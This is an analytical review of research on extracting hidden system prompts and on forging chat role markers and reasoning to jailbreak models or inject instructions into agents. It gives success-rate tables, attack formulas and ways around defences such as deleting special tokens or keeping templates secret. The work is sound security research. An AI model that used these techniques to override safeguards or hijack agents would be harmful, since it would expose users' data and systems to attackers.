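Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt. According to Anthropic's developer page *System prompts*, updates to the prompt for the company's own apps do not apply to its developer interface. The agent reached Claude Opus 4.5 through OpenRouter, so the model probably had no such prompt to reveal. In the first attempt, it described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. Zheng and colleagues still counted the attempt as a success, with a score of 0.874.

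Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, passed with a score of 0.770 although it named three different developers depending on how the agent asked. Altogether, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer at least some of the time. A real system prompt is unlikely to contain that mistake, but a model could easily pick it up from training on text from other companies' chatbots.

The 100% success rate also depends on the threshold. The researchers chose 0.7 after looking at the scores, and only 73.2% of the models would have passed at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. They classified only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, as repeating its prompt word for word. Another 29% of the extractions contained specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines.

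Where an original existed, the agent did well. Its version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text published by xAI, Grok's developer. For one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the similarity was 0.94 to a prompt that other people had recovered from the software itself. In tests with known prompts, the consistency score also had a correlation of 0.94 with the true similarity. But all these tests involved a real prompt, so they don't show how often the score would be high without one. Researchers could measure this by running the agent on models with an empty system prompt and counting how many still reach 0.7.

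*Just Ask* is therefore good evidence that some deployed products reveal their instructions, but weak evidence that all 41 models did. The planted-code test is stronger evidence for the broader claim, although it shows only that a model will repeat one short string.

### Custom GPTs and protective wording

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and tools, so they certainly have hidden prompts. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked the top 12 GPTs in each of eight categories of OpenAI's store. OpenAI's setup tool begins most of these prompts with the same stock phrase, so the researchers asked for everything from that phrase onwards. This request worked on 80.2% of the GPTs.

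The researchers then tried 12 more elaborate methods on the other 19 GPTs. Several well-known jailbreaks never worked, but a long series of invented examples of an assistant complying worked on 84.2% of the GPTs. The researchers also asked for the details of three standard tools, 40 custom tools and 24 files, and got them every time.

To test a defence, the researchers rebuilt some of the GPTs from the leaked material and added protective wording. This wording described the instructions as secret, named common tricks such as role-play, and supplied a harmless text for the model to give instead. The highest leak rate for any attack method fell from 96.3% to 0%. Separate wording for tools and files cut leaks from 100% to 7.4% when the request came from the user, and to 22.2% when it came from outside content.

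Zheng and colleagues got much less from protective wording. They gave four models known prompts and measured how closely the agent's extractions matched them:

| Protection in the prompt | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| None | 0.719 |
| One sentence asking the model not to share the details | 0.676 |
| A long list of extraction tricks and a set refusal | 0.587 |

These results don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues counted a leak when a GPT output its instructions as asked, while a paraphrase can also raise a similarity score. The similarity scores probably also overstate what leaked, because Zheng and colleagues built the test prompts from what the models had said about themselves in the earlier experiment. A model could score well by describing itself again without revealing anything.

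The drop to 0% also has limits as evidence. The reported percentages fit a sample of 27 rebuilt GPTs, and a true leak rate of up to about 10% could still produce no leaks in a sample that small. More importantly, the test reused the earlier attacks, some of which the protective wording named. An adaptive attacker would look for a request that the wording did not cover. Serpa and colleagues' agent could change its approach, and their prompt's list of forbidden forms did not stop most models from leaking.

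Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* advises developers to use protective wording only when absolutely necessary, because it makes the model's task more complex and may worsen its other work.

### What a leaked prompt is worth to an attacker

Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that leaks make targeted attacks possible. This is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it, and Nayan and colleagues evaluated a detector for extraction attempts rather than what attackers do with the leaked text. A direct test would compare the same attacker's success with and without the leaked text, allowing the same number of tries each time. The results may differ depending on whether the leaked text contains safety rules, separators or tool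 names.

A paraphrase of a safety rule may be enough to help an attacker. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in more detail once the user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who learns of this exception can claim to be a teacher. But many attackers would try that anyway, so the leak might save them only a few attempts.

An attacker can use a separator only if they have the exact string or one close enough to fool the model. Most of the extractions in *Just Ask* were paraphrases, so they would not have contained a separator. The planted code is better evidence of whether a model will repeat one, because a random code resembles a random separator, and most models repeated the code exactly. But typed imitations of special tokens can also fool models, so an exact copy may be little more useful than a good guess. If the application changes its separator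 with every request, the attacker must also use the copy before it expires.

Tool names could help an attacker word an instruction that an agent will carry out. Wu and colleagues tried to make GPTs misuse their image generator, Python and web browser, and named the tool in each request. Direct requests worked on 33.3% to 47.7% of the GPTs, depending on the tool. The same requests worked on more than 90% when the researchers put them in an uploaded file, which shows that the source of an instruction affects whether a GPT follows it. The results don't measure the value of a leaked name, because these were standard tools that every user knows about, and the researchers did not try the attack without the names.

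Wu and colleagues used the leaked names, functions and parameters of custom tools to rebuild the GPTs well enough to test attacks and defences on the copies. An attacker could also practise on such a copy without the original developer noticing.

### Should providers publish their prompts?

Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for its Claude apps, with an archive going back to July 2024, and xAI has published Grok's. Anthropic's page presents the prompts as information about how Claude behaves and gives no security reason for publishing them. The argument that secrecy protects little comes mainly from researchers. Zheng and colleagues tell developers to treat system prompts as effectively public. Serpa and colleagues cite the same advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and point out that public collections already contain leaked prompts from more than 30 AI products.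 They recommend keeping passwords and other secrets out of the prompt and enforcing important rules with software outside the model.

Anthropic publishes only part of Claude's system prompt. Its page covers one version, which some chats use when web search is off, and leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. When Willison asked Claude for these descriptions, he received a list of 23 tools (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 also explained unpublished rules for ending abusive conversations, as Willison reported in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.

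Publishing prompts also helps people who aren't attackers. Willison compares successive versions to see what Anthropic has changed, and researchers can use a published prompt to check an extraction, as Zheng and colleagues did with Grok's. The objection is that publication gives attackers the exact wording of the rules. How much this matters depends on how the rules work. Under Fable 5.1's prompt, Claude may reproduce poems and lyrics first published before 1929, but must rely on its own knowledge of the date rather than what the user says, so someone who has read the rule gains nothing by lying about a song's age. However, the prompt also instructs Claude that once it has refused such a request, it should keep refusing reworded versions for the rest of the conversation, so a reader learns to start a new conversation.

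## What does an attacker gain from role markers, and must they be exact?

Developers of open-weight models publish the role markers with the weights, so attackers don't need to extract them from the model. Early attacks used these published markers and show what an attacker gains from having the exact string. Later attacks also had to work on models whose templates are secret.

### Leaving markers out and putting words in

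Jiang and colleagues tried two attacks on eight models from 2023 and 2024. In the first, which they call format mismatch, the attacker changes or leaves out the markers around a harmful request, so that it no longer resembles the conversations in which the model learned to refuse. The second, message overflow, is the attack that raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from zero to 84.2%. In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker sends

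x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

where s is the first few words of a willing answer. When the researchers lengthened s from zero to nine tokens, the average probability of a harmful answer to 50 test requests rose with it. Leaving out all the markers made a harmful answer about ten billion times more probable. A factor that large proves little by itself, because the original probability must have been minute, so success rates are a better guide.

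The table gives the share of 520 requests that each open model answered harmfully, according to the Llama-Guard-2 classifier.

| Model | Plain request | All markers left out | OpenAI's template instead | Same three-word opening every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |

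On every model except Vicuna, leaving out the markers weakened refusals much more than using another company's template. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. These models apparently refused harmful requests whenever the prompt looked like a chat, even with the wrong markers.

Message overflow also worked on closed models. With the three-word opening, Gemini gave harmful answers to 83.5% of requests, GPT-3.5 to 51.0%, Claude 3 to 24.2% and Claude 2.1 to 8.5%. An opening tailored to each request raised Claude 2.1's rate to 83.1% but lowered Claude 3's to 11.0%. The researchers could not try format mismatch on Gemini or Claude because the models' developer interfaces did not let users change the template.

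Both attacks also made other jailbreaks more effective. GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak prompts by varying existing ones, succeeded on Llama-2 7.3% of the time by itself and 83.3% of the time when the attacker also left out the role markers.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Vicuna on examples of their attacks. After 20 passes through the examples, no variant succeeded more than 6.4% of the time, but Vicuna's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The training and test examples came from the same few attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a new attack.

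Message overflow requires the attacker to be able to end the sequence in the middle of the assistant's turn, because nothing follows s in the formula. Someone typing into an ordinary chat page controls only m. The service adds the real end marker and assistant marker after whatever the user types, so the forged opening ends up inside the user's message.

### Making user text pass for an answer

*SQL Injection Jailbreak* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to disguise the real assistant marker at the end of the prompt. The method is named after an attack on databases in which the attacker types the symbol that starts a comment, so that the database ignores the rest of the command. Language models have no comment symbol, so the researchers instead put a copy of the assistant marker and the opening of a compliant answer into the user's message, worded so that the real marker would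 look like part of an answer already under way. If this works, the model takes the user's text for the beginning of its own answer and continues it.

They tested 50 harmful requests on five small open models of the time. The table gives the success rate and the average seconds taken to build each attack prompt. GCG and AutoDAN are older attacks that search by trial and error for a prompt that works. ReNeLLM disguises the request, for example as a programming task.

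| Model | No attack | SQL Injection Jailbreak | GCG | AutoDAN | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 100%, 2.4 s | 90%, 160 s | 72%, 26 s | 100%, 48 s |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 100%, 2.5 s | 18%, 1,172 s | 26%, 557 s | 96%, 183 s |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% | 100%, 4.6 s | 58%, 413 s | 66%, 134 s | 100%, 62 s |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 100%, 2.9 s | 90%, 10 s | 100%, 13 s | 100%, 50 s |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16% | 100%, 7.2 s | 84%, 38 s | 98%, 6.6 s | 100%, 32 s |

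The time saved is more impressive than the 100% success rate, since ReNeLLM came close to that rate. An attacker who knows the marker can fill in a nearly fixed prompt instead of searching for one. On Llama-2, this took 2.5 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for GCG.

The success rates come from a lenient test. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and the program could try up to seven prompts for each request. By this test, Mistral answered 88% of the requests with no attack. GPT-4o mini also rated the harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for the new attack were between 4.42 and 4.96, so most of the replies were harmful as well as free of the listed refusal phrases.

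The forged marker's contribution is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues removed the willing opening, the success rate fell by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and from 100% to zero on Llama-2. Removing the passage that introduced the forged marker lowered it by only 6.8 points on average, and by 28 on Llama-2. These smaller drops probably understate the marker's effect, because the attack also places copies of it inside the willing opening. In one example on Llama-2, the probability of a refusal was 0.93 without these extra copies and 0.0025 with them. But this was a single request, and the instructions in the two prompts also differed slightly.

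The researchers had to guess the markers of closed models. They found a format for GPT-3.5 in Microsoft's documentation, but a filter seemed to react to the exact marker, so they altered it slightly. The altered marker succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% of those to GPT-4o mini. On GPT-4, the exact and altered markers both succeeded 70% of the time. The researchers had no documentation for two of ByteDance's Doubao models, so they used DeepSeek's marker, which succeeded 94% and 92% of the time. With no attack, none of the five closed models answered more than 28% of the requests.

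The Doubao results support the conclusion that a guessed marker can work without being the right one, especially in an attack that relies so heavily on an opening that signals compliance. Zhao and colleagues take them as a sign that attackers can infer how a service builds its prompts, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support. The models are also out of date now, as are the defences the researchers tested, including Self-Reminder-Key, which adds random tokens after the user's message.

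### Forged reasoning, with and without its markers

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often between dedicated markers. This gives attackers another role to imitate. A model is supposed to act on the conclusions of its reasoning, so a forged conclusion could be more useful to an attacker than a forged request.

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested this on three current open-weight models in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*. They gave each model a database of 150 fictional bank customers and told it never to share personal details. Each attack message contained a short piece of forged reasoning, such as a claim that the user had already passed an identity check, followed by a request for the data. They sent every model 100 such messages, ten times each, first with reasoning markers around the forged passage and then without. They counted an attack as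 successful if any complete database entry appeared in the model's reasoning or answer.

| Model | Without reasoning markers | With |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

The markers more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The gap on Qwen3.8-27B is harder to judge because each figure comes from a thousand runs that repeat the same 100 messages, which provide less information than a thousand different messages would. It is surprising that GLM-5.3-Flash reacted most strongly, because according to Illendula and colleagues, the GLM-5 generation handles reasoning in a separate channel and no longer uses these markers. They suggest that the model may have kept a sensitivity to them from older text, which would mean that even an obsolete marker can work.

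A second experiment used longer forgeries and a more realistic setting. An agent had to summarise a business document that contained the attacker's text. One version was meant to make the agent open a connection through which an outsider could read secrets on the machine, and the other to make it add a back door to a software project. The researchers wrote each attack in three styles: the target model's own reasoning, another model's reasoning, and instructions of the kind a user might give. To get authentic reasoning, they openly asked each model to do the tasks and copied what it wrote. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with reasoning markers, then the rate without them, from 50 runs each.

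| Target and task | Target's own style | Other model's style | User's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, secrets | 42% / 8% | 20% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, back door | 50% / 10% | 14% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, secrets | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2, back door | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On MiniMax-M2.5, the attack succeeded most often when the text was in the model's own style and included role markers. The markers made success about five times as likely for text in that style, but had no effect for text in a user's style. Almost all attempts on GLM-5.2 failed.

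Markers also affected whether the user would hear about the attack. When GLM-5.2 was given MiniMax's forged reasoning about the secrets, its final answer omitted the suspicious text in 92% of runs with markers and 22% without. Almost none of these attacks succeeded, so the missing warning would usually have been the only harm to the user, but an attacker can try again if the user doesn't notice the first attempt.

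Illendula and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison of styles, which is that reasoning copied from the target also contains the target's own plan for the task, and a model may carry out its own plan more easily. The instructions in a user's style also presented the task as a security exercise, whereas the forged reasoning was a record of someone working through it. The comparison of markers is better controlled because the text between the markers was the same.

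### Turning a web page into a user's instruction

In a prompt injection, the attacker's text usually reaches the model in a tool's output, which models learn to treat as information. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested whether forged role markers could make this text pass as an instruction from the user. They put the target model's own system marker before an attention-grabbing sentence and its user marker before the malicious instruction. For comparison, they planted the same text without markers. The tests came from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections in which an agent does a job for a user and one of its tools returns text containing the attacker's instruction.

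| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, own markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, own markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

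The researchers also wrote fake seven-turn conversations in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the malicious action is necessary. An attacker who can't talk to the model can still plant a whole conversation like this in a web page. On average, these conversations succeeded in 7.7% of InjecAgent tests when ordinary words such as "user" preceded each turn, and in 52.3% when the target's own markers replaced those words. On AgentDojo, the averages were 20.0% and 39.0%. The conversations were otherwise the same, so nearly all of the difference must come from the markers.

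Adding forged markers for other roles often raised the attack's success rate further. When the attacker's text ended with fake reasoning in which the model agreed to the request, success against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo rose from 54.8% to 66.1%. A fake tool call raised it to 69.4%.

Forged markers had little effect on Grok-2 in InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which has little more than a light separator between turns, whereas Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5 have short, explicit markers for every role. They argue that a clear marker makes a forgery more convincing because the model has learned to rely on it. This is plausible, but the AgentDojo results fit it poorly. There, forged markers tripled the success rate against Grok-2, a gain of 13 percentage points, compared with 16 for Llama-4. Grok-2 is also the only model in the study with such a sparse template, so something else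 about the model could explain its InjecAgent result. This is too little evidence for developers to conclude that vaguer markers would be safer.

### Borrowing another model's template

Chang and colleagues then gave each model forgeries in the other models' templates. The table compares the results for the six open models, with averages calculated from the study's success rates for each model and template.

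| Text around the instruction | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 15% | 5% |
| Another model's template, average | 11% | 9% |
| Another model's template, best one for each target | 24% | 16% |
| The target's own template | 46% | 32% |

An attacker who picked a wrong template at random would gain almost nothing, and on InjecAgent would do slightly worse than with plain text. Trying several wrong templates and keeping the best would recover part of the advantage of using the right one. The results varied widely between models. GLM-4.5 obeyed 57.2% of the InjecAgent instructions when they were in its own template and no more than 0.3% when they were in any other. Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 have similar templates, and each was nearly as vulnerable to the other's as to its own.

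To test this connection, the researchers used a language model to turn each template into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. The more a borrowed template resembled the target's own, the more often the attack succeeded. They point out that if a borrowed template succeeds unusually often, the target's hidden template probably resembles it, so an outsider can learn about the hidden template from the agent's behaviour alone.

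Tests on three closed models with open relatives give some idea of how reliable that inference is. The pairs are GPT-4o and GPT-oss, Grok-3 and Grok-2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma-3. If companies use similar templates throughout a model family, the relative's template should work best. It did for all three models on AgentDojo, although for Gemini its lead over Qwen-3's template was only 10.3% to 10.1%. On InjecAgent, the relative's template was not the best for any of them. Grok-3, for example, obeyed 50.9% of the instructions in Gemma-3's template and 19.7% of those in Grok-2's. An attacker who relied on one set of tests could therefore infer the wrong family, though this might not matter to them, because a template that works half the time is useful either way.

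Borrowed templates were generally more effective on the closed models than on the open ones. On the closed models, they beat plain text in 31 of the 42 combinations of model, template and test collection. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can put several templates around the same instruction. Chang and colleagues found that this mixture beat plain text on all three models they tried, and that its success varied less than that of a single randomly chosen template.

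They also changed 10% of the characters in the forged markers at random. The attacks became weaker but still worked better than plain text on Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4. This helps answer a possible objection to the study, that the software running the models may have turned typed markers into genuine special tokens, giving the native template an advantage no imitation could match. Damaged markers are less likely to be converted this way, yet they kept much of their effect.

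### A harmless test that guides the search

Trying the templates of known models works only if the target's template resembles one of them. Phantom, an attack by Deng and colleagues, can go beyond known templates because it uses the target's replies alone to check whether a forged template is getting closer to the real one.

The test relies on counting. The researchers tell a model to number its replies, and it labels its first reply as number one. They then give it a document containing a forged exchange, in which the assistant has supposedly already given reply number two. If the model numbers its next reply three, it has counted the forged turn as part of the conversation. If it answers with number two, it has treated the forgery as mere text in a document. Repeating this with different documents gives each template a score:

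score = replies numbered three / (replies numbered two + replies numbered three)

A template that gets 30 threes and 20 twos, for instance, scores 0.6. Replies with neither number don't count. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's workings or have to ask for anything harmful, so refusals can't interfere. A score is also more informative than a single success or failure, because it can show that one imperfect template is better than another. A program can use this to decide which variants to try next.

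Phantom started from 78 public templates and searched for better ones over 100 rounds. Deng and colleagues compared it with a fixed template taken from an open model related to each target. They tested both on AgentDojo with eight agents, seven using closed models and one using the open DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Phantom | 79.76% |
| Fixed borrowed template | 54.09% |
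| Best plain-text injection | 39.86% |

The search therefore added about 26 percentage points to the success rate an attacker could get by borrowing. Phantom's gain over plain text varied widely by model. Success rose from 3.5% to 90.7% against Gemini 3 Flash and from 77.8% to 91.8% against DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 36.5% to 38.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The 79.76% doesn't measure the counting test alone. The main description of Phantom presents the count as the guide for the search, but according to an appendix, the headline runs used direct feedback from attacks on the target. Another version used the count to guide its search, then tried its 20 best templates in real attacks. In AgentDojo's office setting, which was the hardest, the direct-feedback version succeeded 60.1% of the time on average. The counting version succeeded 52.6% of the time and used about a third as many tokens.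 It was slightly ahead on GPT-4.1, at 77.3% to 76.0%, but on Gemini 3 Flash it succeeded only 35.1% of the time, against 72.7%. For most of these models, whether the model counted a forged turn was evidently a good guide to whether it would obey one.

Even the cheaper version's success rates are somewhat inflated. For each malicious task, the researchers chose whichever of the 20 templates worked best and reported its success on the same tests used to select it. A real attacker might have to choose a template before knowing how well it would work in a new situation.

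Deng and colleagues also used Phantom to examine 942 commercial agents at a large technology company, and found about 70 vulnerabilities that the vendors confirmed. In the most serious example, they put a forged conversation into the comments on a public web page. When an agent on a cloud service visited the page to summarise it, the researchers gained full control of the user's virtual desktop. The attack therefore works outside test collections, but it is unclear how much the search contributed, because they don't report how many of the same agents could have been compromised with plain text or a borrowed template.

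Another of their experiments tested whether markers must be exact. They took attacks that had worked on Qwen3-8B only with a forged template, altered the template in several ways, and measured the probability that the model would begin the tool call the attacker wanted.

| Change to the forged template | Probability of the tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Each marker split into separate characters | 99.99% |
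| Angle brackets replaced by their web-page codes | 46.29% |
| Angle brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0% |

The researchers' choice of attacks largely determined the results in the first and last rows, so the rows between them are the informative ones. Splitting a marker destroys the special token but leaves the same characters, and this made almost no difference. Removing the brackets but keeping the role names stopped the attack. Qwen3-8B was apparently reacting to text that looked like a marker, whether or not it contained the special token.

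### What makes text resemble a user's

Phantom's counting test shows from outside whether a model has accepted a forged turn. Ye and colleagues measured something similar from inside, with the classifiers that they had trained to read a text's role from a model's activations. They define a token's Userness as

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ stands for the model's activations at token t and P is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to a user's message. The Userness of a passage is the average over its tokens. Because the classifiers had learned only the effect of markers, a high score means that a passage affects the model much as genuine user markers would.

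Ye and colleagues first put real users' messages inside tool markers, where Userness should be close to zero. It averaged between 76% and 88% in four open-weight models, because the style of the messages influenced it more than the genuine markers around them did.

They then wrote 212 templates for planting a command in a web page. The command itself never changed, and told an agent to upload a file of passwords and similar secrets. The templates differed in what surrounded it:

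- 73 stated in ordinary words where the text came from, such as the user or a tool.
- 42 used markers from 14 other models.
- 67 were variations on chat templates, with changes such as different capital letters, different spacing or missing pieces.
- 30 were controls with no hint of a role.

The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b and was asked only to summarise the page. Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to the user, but these made up the entire top 5% by Userness. Some used other models' role markers, and others included a plain statement that the user had written the text. In 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen templates, the agent sent the file about 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

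This could simply mean that naming the user is a good trick and happens to raise Userness as well. To check, the researchers fitted a model that included both:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 D₁ − 0.64 D₂

Here p is the probability of success and U is Userness. D₁ is 1 if the template attributes the command to the user, D₂ is 1 if it attributes it to a tool, and both are otherwise 0. For templates that attribute the command to the user, the formula gives a 33% chance of success at a Userness of 0.1 and 62% at 0.3, so Userness helped predict success even among templates that claimed the same source.

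The experiment can't prove that Userness causes the agent to obey, because the researchers changed Userness only by changing the wording, which might affect obedience in other ways. They also used only one command and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which was easier to attack than the others. In an earlier test by the same researchers, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and no more than 2% of the time on the other models.

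Chang and colleagues found that imitation worked much less well on gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family. On InjecAgent, the model obeyed 14.1% of instructions in its own template and at most 0.5% in any other model's. On AgentDojo, the best borrowed template reached 10.8%, compared with 51.4% for its own. The two studies used different model sizes, commands and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A template can raise Userness, but not enough to make a more resistant model obey.

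Imitating the model's reasoning seems to be more effective than imitating a user. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, without any reasoning markers, to the injections that had mostly failed, and the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model they tested. In jailbreak tests, forged reasoning worked 60% of the time with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and 63% of the time with a plausible one.

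Much smaller features did affect whether attacks succeeded. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the phrase "The user", which often opens that model's reasoning, lowered the success rate of forged reasoning from 61% to 42%. Rewriting the forgery's clipped sentences as normal prose lowered it to 26%. "The user" therefore worked as a control keyword, although it is an ordinary phrase that no list of special tokens would contain.

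These models responded to style alone far more than MiniMax-M2.5 did in tests by Illendula and colleagues, where forged reasoning without markers succeeded at most 10% of the time. Ye and colleagues tested mainly OpenAI models and used different attacks, so the gap may not reflect a general change. But it counts against Ye and colleagues' broader claim that markers matter little once the style is right.

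### How much does a secret template protect?

If a company hides its template, an attacker's first guess is less likely to work. Chang and colleagues found that a wrong template was usually far less effective than the right one, which suggests that hiding the template can help a good deal. Hiding can't protect an open-weight model, whose template is public, or an application whose users can find out that it runs on one.

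An attacker can keep guessing after the first try, though. Phantom's counting test can rank guesses without a single harmful request, and the search only needs to find a template that works. The attacker may not have to repeat the search often, either. Unlike a separator, which belongs to one application, a role marker belongs to the model, so a good imitation could work in many applications built on it. But the cheaper version of Phantom used about 63 million tokens in the office tests alone, and a company might notice that much traffic.

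Keeping the template secret doesn't stop attacks that don't use it. An attacker can write like a user, state that the text comes from the user, or copy the style of the model's reasoning without using any hidden string. The style of the reasoning is also hard to hide. Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that made models with private reasoning reveal some of it in their visible answers, and they found the styles of several model families similar enough to use one set of examples for all of them.

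## Does hiding, escaping or deleting markers stop these attacks?

A secret template is harder to imitate, but secrecy is little use if the service itself adds the genuine markers to an attacker's text.

### Secret templates and developer interfaces

MetaBreak, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, can't insert special tokens directly into chatbots that run on proprietary models, so the researchers used the companies' developer APIs instead. These accept a list of labelled messages, so an attacker can label a few words of a compliant answer as the assistant's, and the service puts the right markers around them.

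In 2025, the researchers tried forged assistant messages on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 with requests on 44 unsafe topics. GPT-4.1 complied with 55.5% of the requests, compared with 23.4% without an attack. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 59.1% and 23.6%. Some of the requests were mild, such as drafting a lease, which probably explains the high baseline. A program that rewrote the requests in persuasive language did better on GPT-4.1 (67.5%) and worse on Claude Opus 4 (38.4%). The forged messages worked without any knowledge of the template.

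A provider can't reject all assistant messages, because applications use them to resend the earlier conversation. It could instead keep its own record of each conversation and use it to check that the model wrote the assistant messages an application sends. That would address the weakness whether or not the template was secret.

### Deleting special tokens

A service can also delete any special tokens that users type. This is a form of sanitisation, which means removing or escaping control terms in untrusted text before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tested this defence on four open-weight models from 2024.

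MetaBreak tested attacks on a copy of an ordinary chat service, which adds a real assistant marker after the user's text. With that marker in place, the attack used by Jiang and colleagues, which forges the start of a willing reply, got answers to 29.0% of requests, hardly more than with no attack. MetaBreak instead spreads the forged start over several short assistant turns. Because these turns already follow one another, the real marker at the end fits the pattern.

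| Model | No attack | MetaBreak | MetaBreak, special tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 31.6% | 87.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32.3% | 45.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2 | 10.2% | 45.5% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 37.7% | 69.8% | 26.8% |
| Average | 28.0% | 62.0% | 26.4% |

On average, deleting the special tokens removed the attack's entire gain. The researchers then recovered most of it by replacing each special token with an ordinary one.

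This works because a model uses a token's ID number to look up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and bases all its later calculations on that list rather than on the token's characters. Two tokens with nearly the same embedding have nearly the same effect, even if one is a reserved marker and the other is a meaningless scrap of text. A filter that deletes special tokens would leave the scrap in place because it isn't a special token.

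Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on their direction. Substitutes chosen that way worked on Gemma-2 but confused Qwen-2.5, because in most models the embeddings of ordinary tokens are much longer than those of special tokens. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose substitutes by distance:

d(v, w) = |v − w|

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and a special token's embedding was (0.3, 0.4). An ordinary token at (3, 4) has a perfect cosine similarity of 1 with it, but its embedding is ten times as long and lies 4.5 away. Another ordinary token at (0.4, 0.3) has a slightly lower similarity of 0.96 but is only 0.14 away, so it is the better substitute.

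The attack succeeded about as often with the closest substitutes as with real special tokens, but it depended on a close match. On Phi-4, lowering the similarity score from 83.1% to 77.1% cut the success rate by 33.9 percentage points.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in prompt injection. On Llama-3.1, the embedding of the nearest ordinary token restored an attack that had depended on a special token. An attacker who searched for such neighbours found them in three of the four model families tested.

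Finding the nearest token requires the model's embeddings, so this method doesn't work on proprietary models. Zhu and colleagues didn't need it on the live services Poe and HuggingChat, which host many companies' models, because neither appeared to delete special tokens. To test this, they asked models on each service to repeat a word with a special token in the middle. If the service had removed the token, the reply should have been the plain word.

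An attacker may not need embeddings. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) planted the same instruction in data that five open-weight models had to process. The instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time without markers and 99.9% of the time inside a user turn forged with the exact markers. A filter that deleted the markers lowered the 99.9% to 74.6%. But with misspelled markers the instruction succeeded 93.0% of the time, with or without the filter, because the filter matched only the correct spelling.

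Deletion also damages legitimate text. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which a model had to copy, count or edit its own markers, as a programmer might ask. The models got 8.5% of these right with no filter and 2.2% with deletion. The score without a filter was low partly because writing out a marker can end the model's turn. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 89.1%, so deletion mainly affects people who work with text that contains markers.

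### Escaping

Escaping keeps the text but rewrites characters that could have a special function. Websites do this so that visitors can't insert code into a page. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether escaping also protects a prompt.

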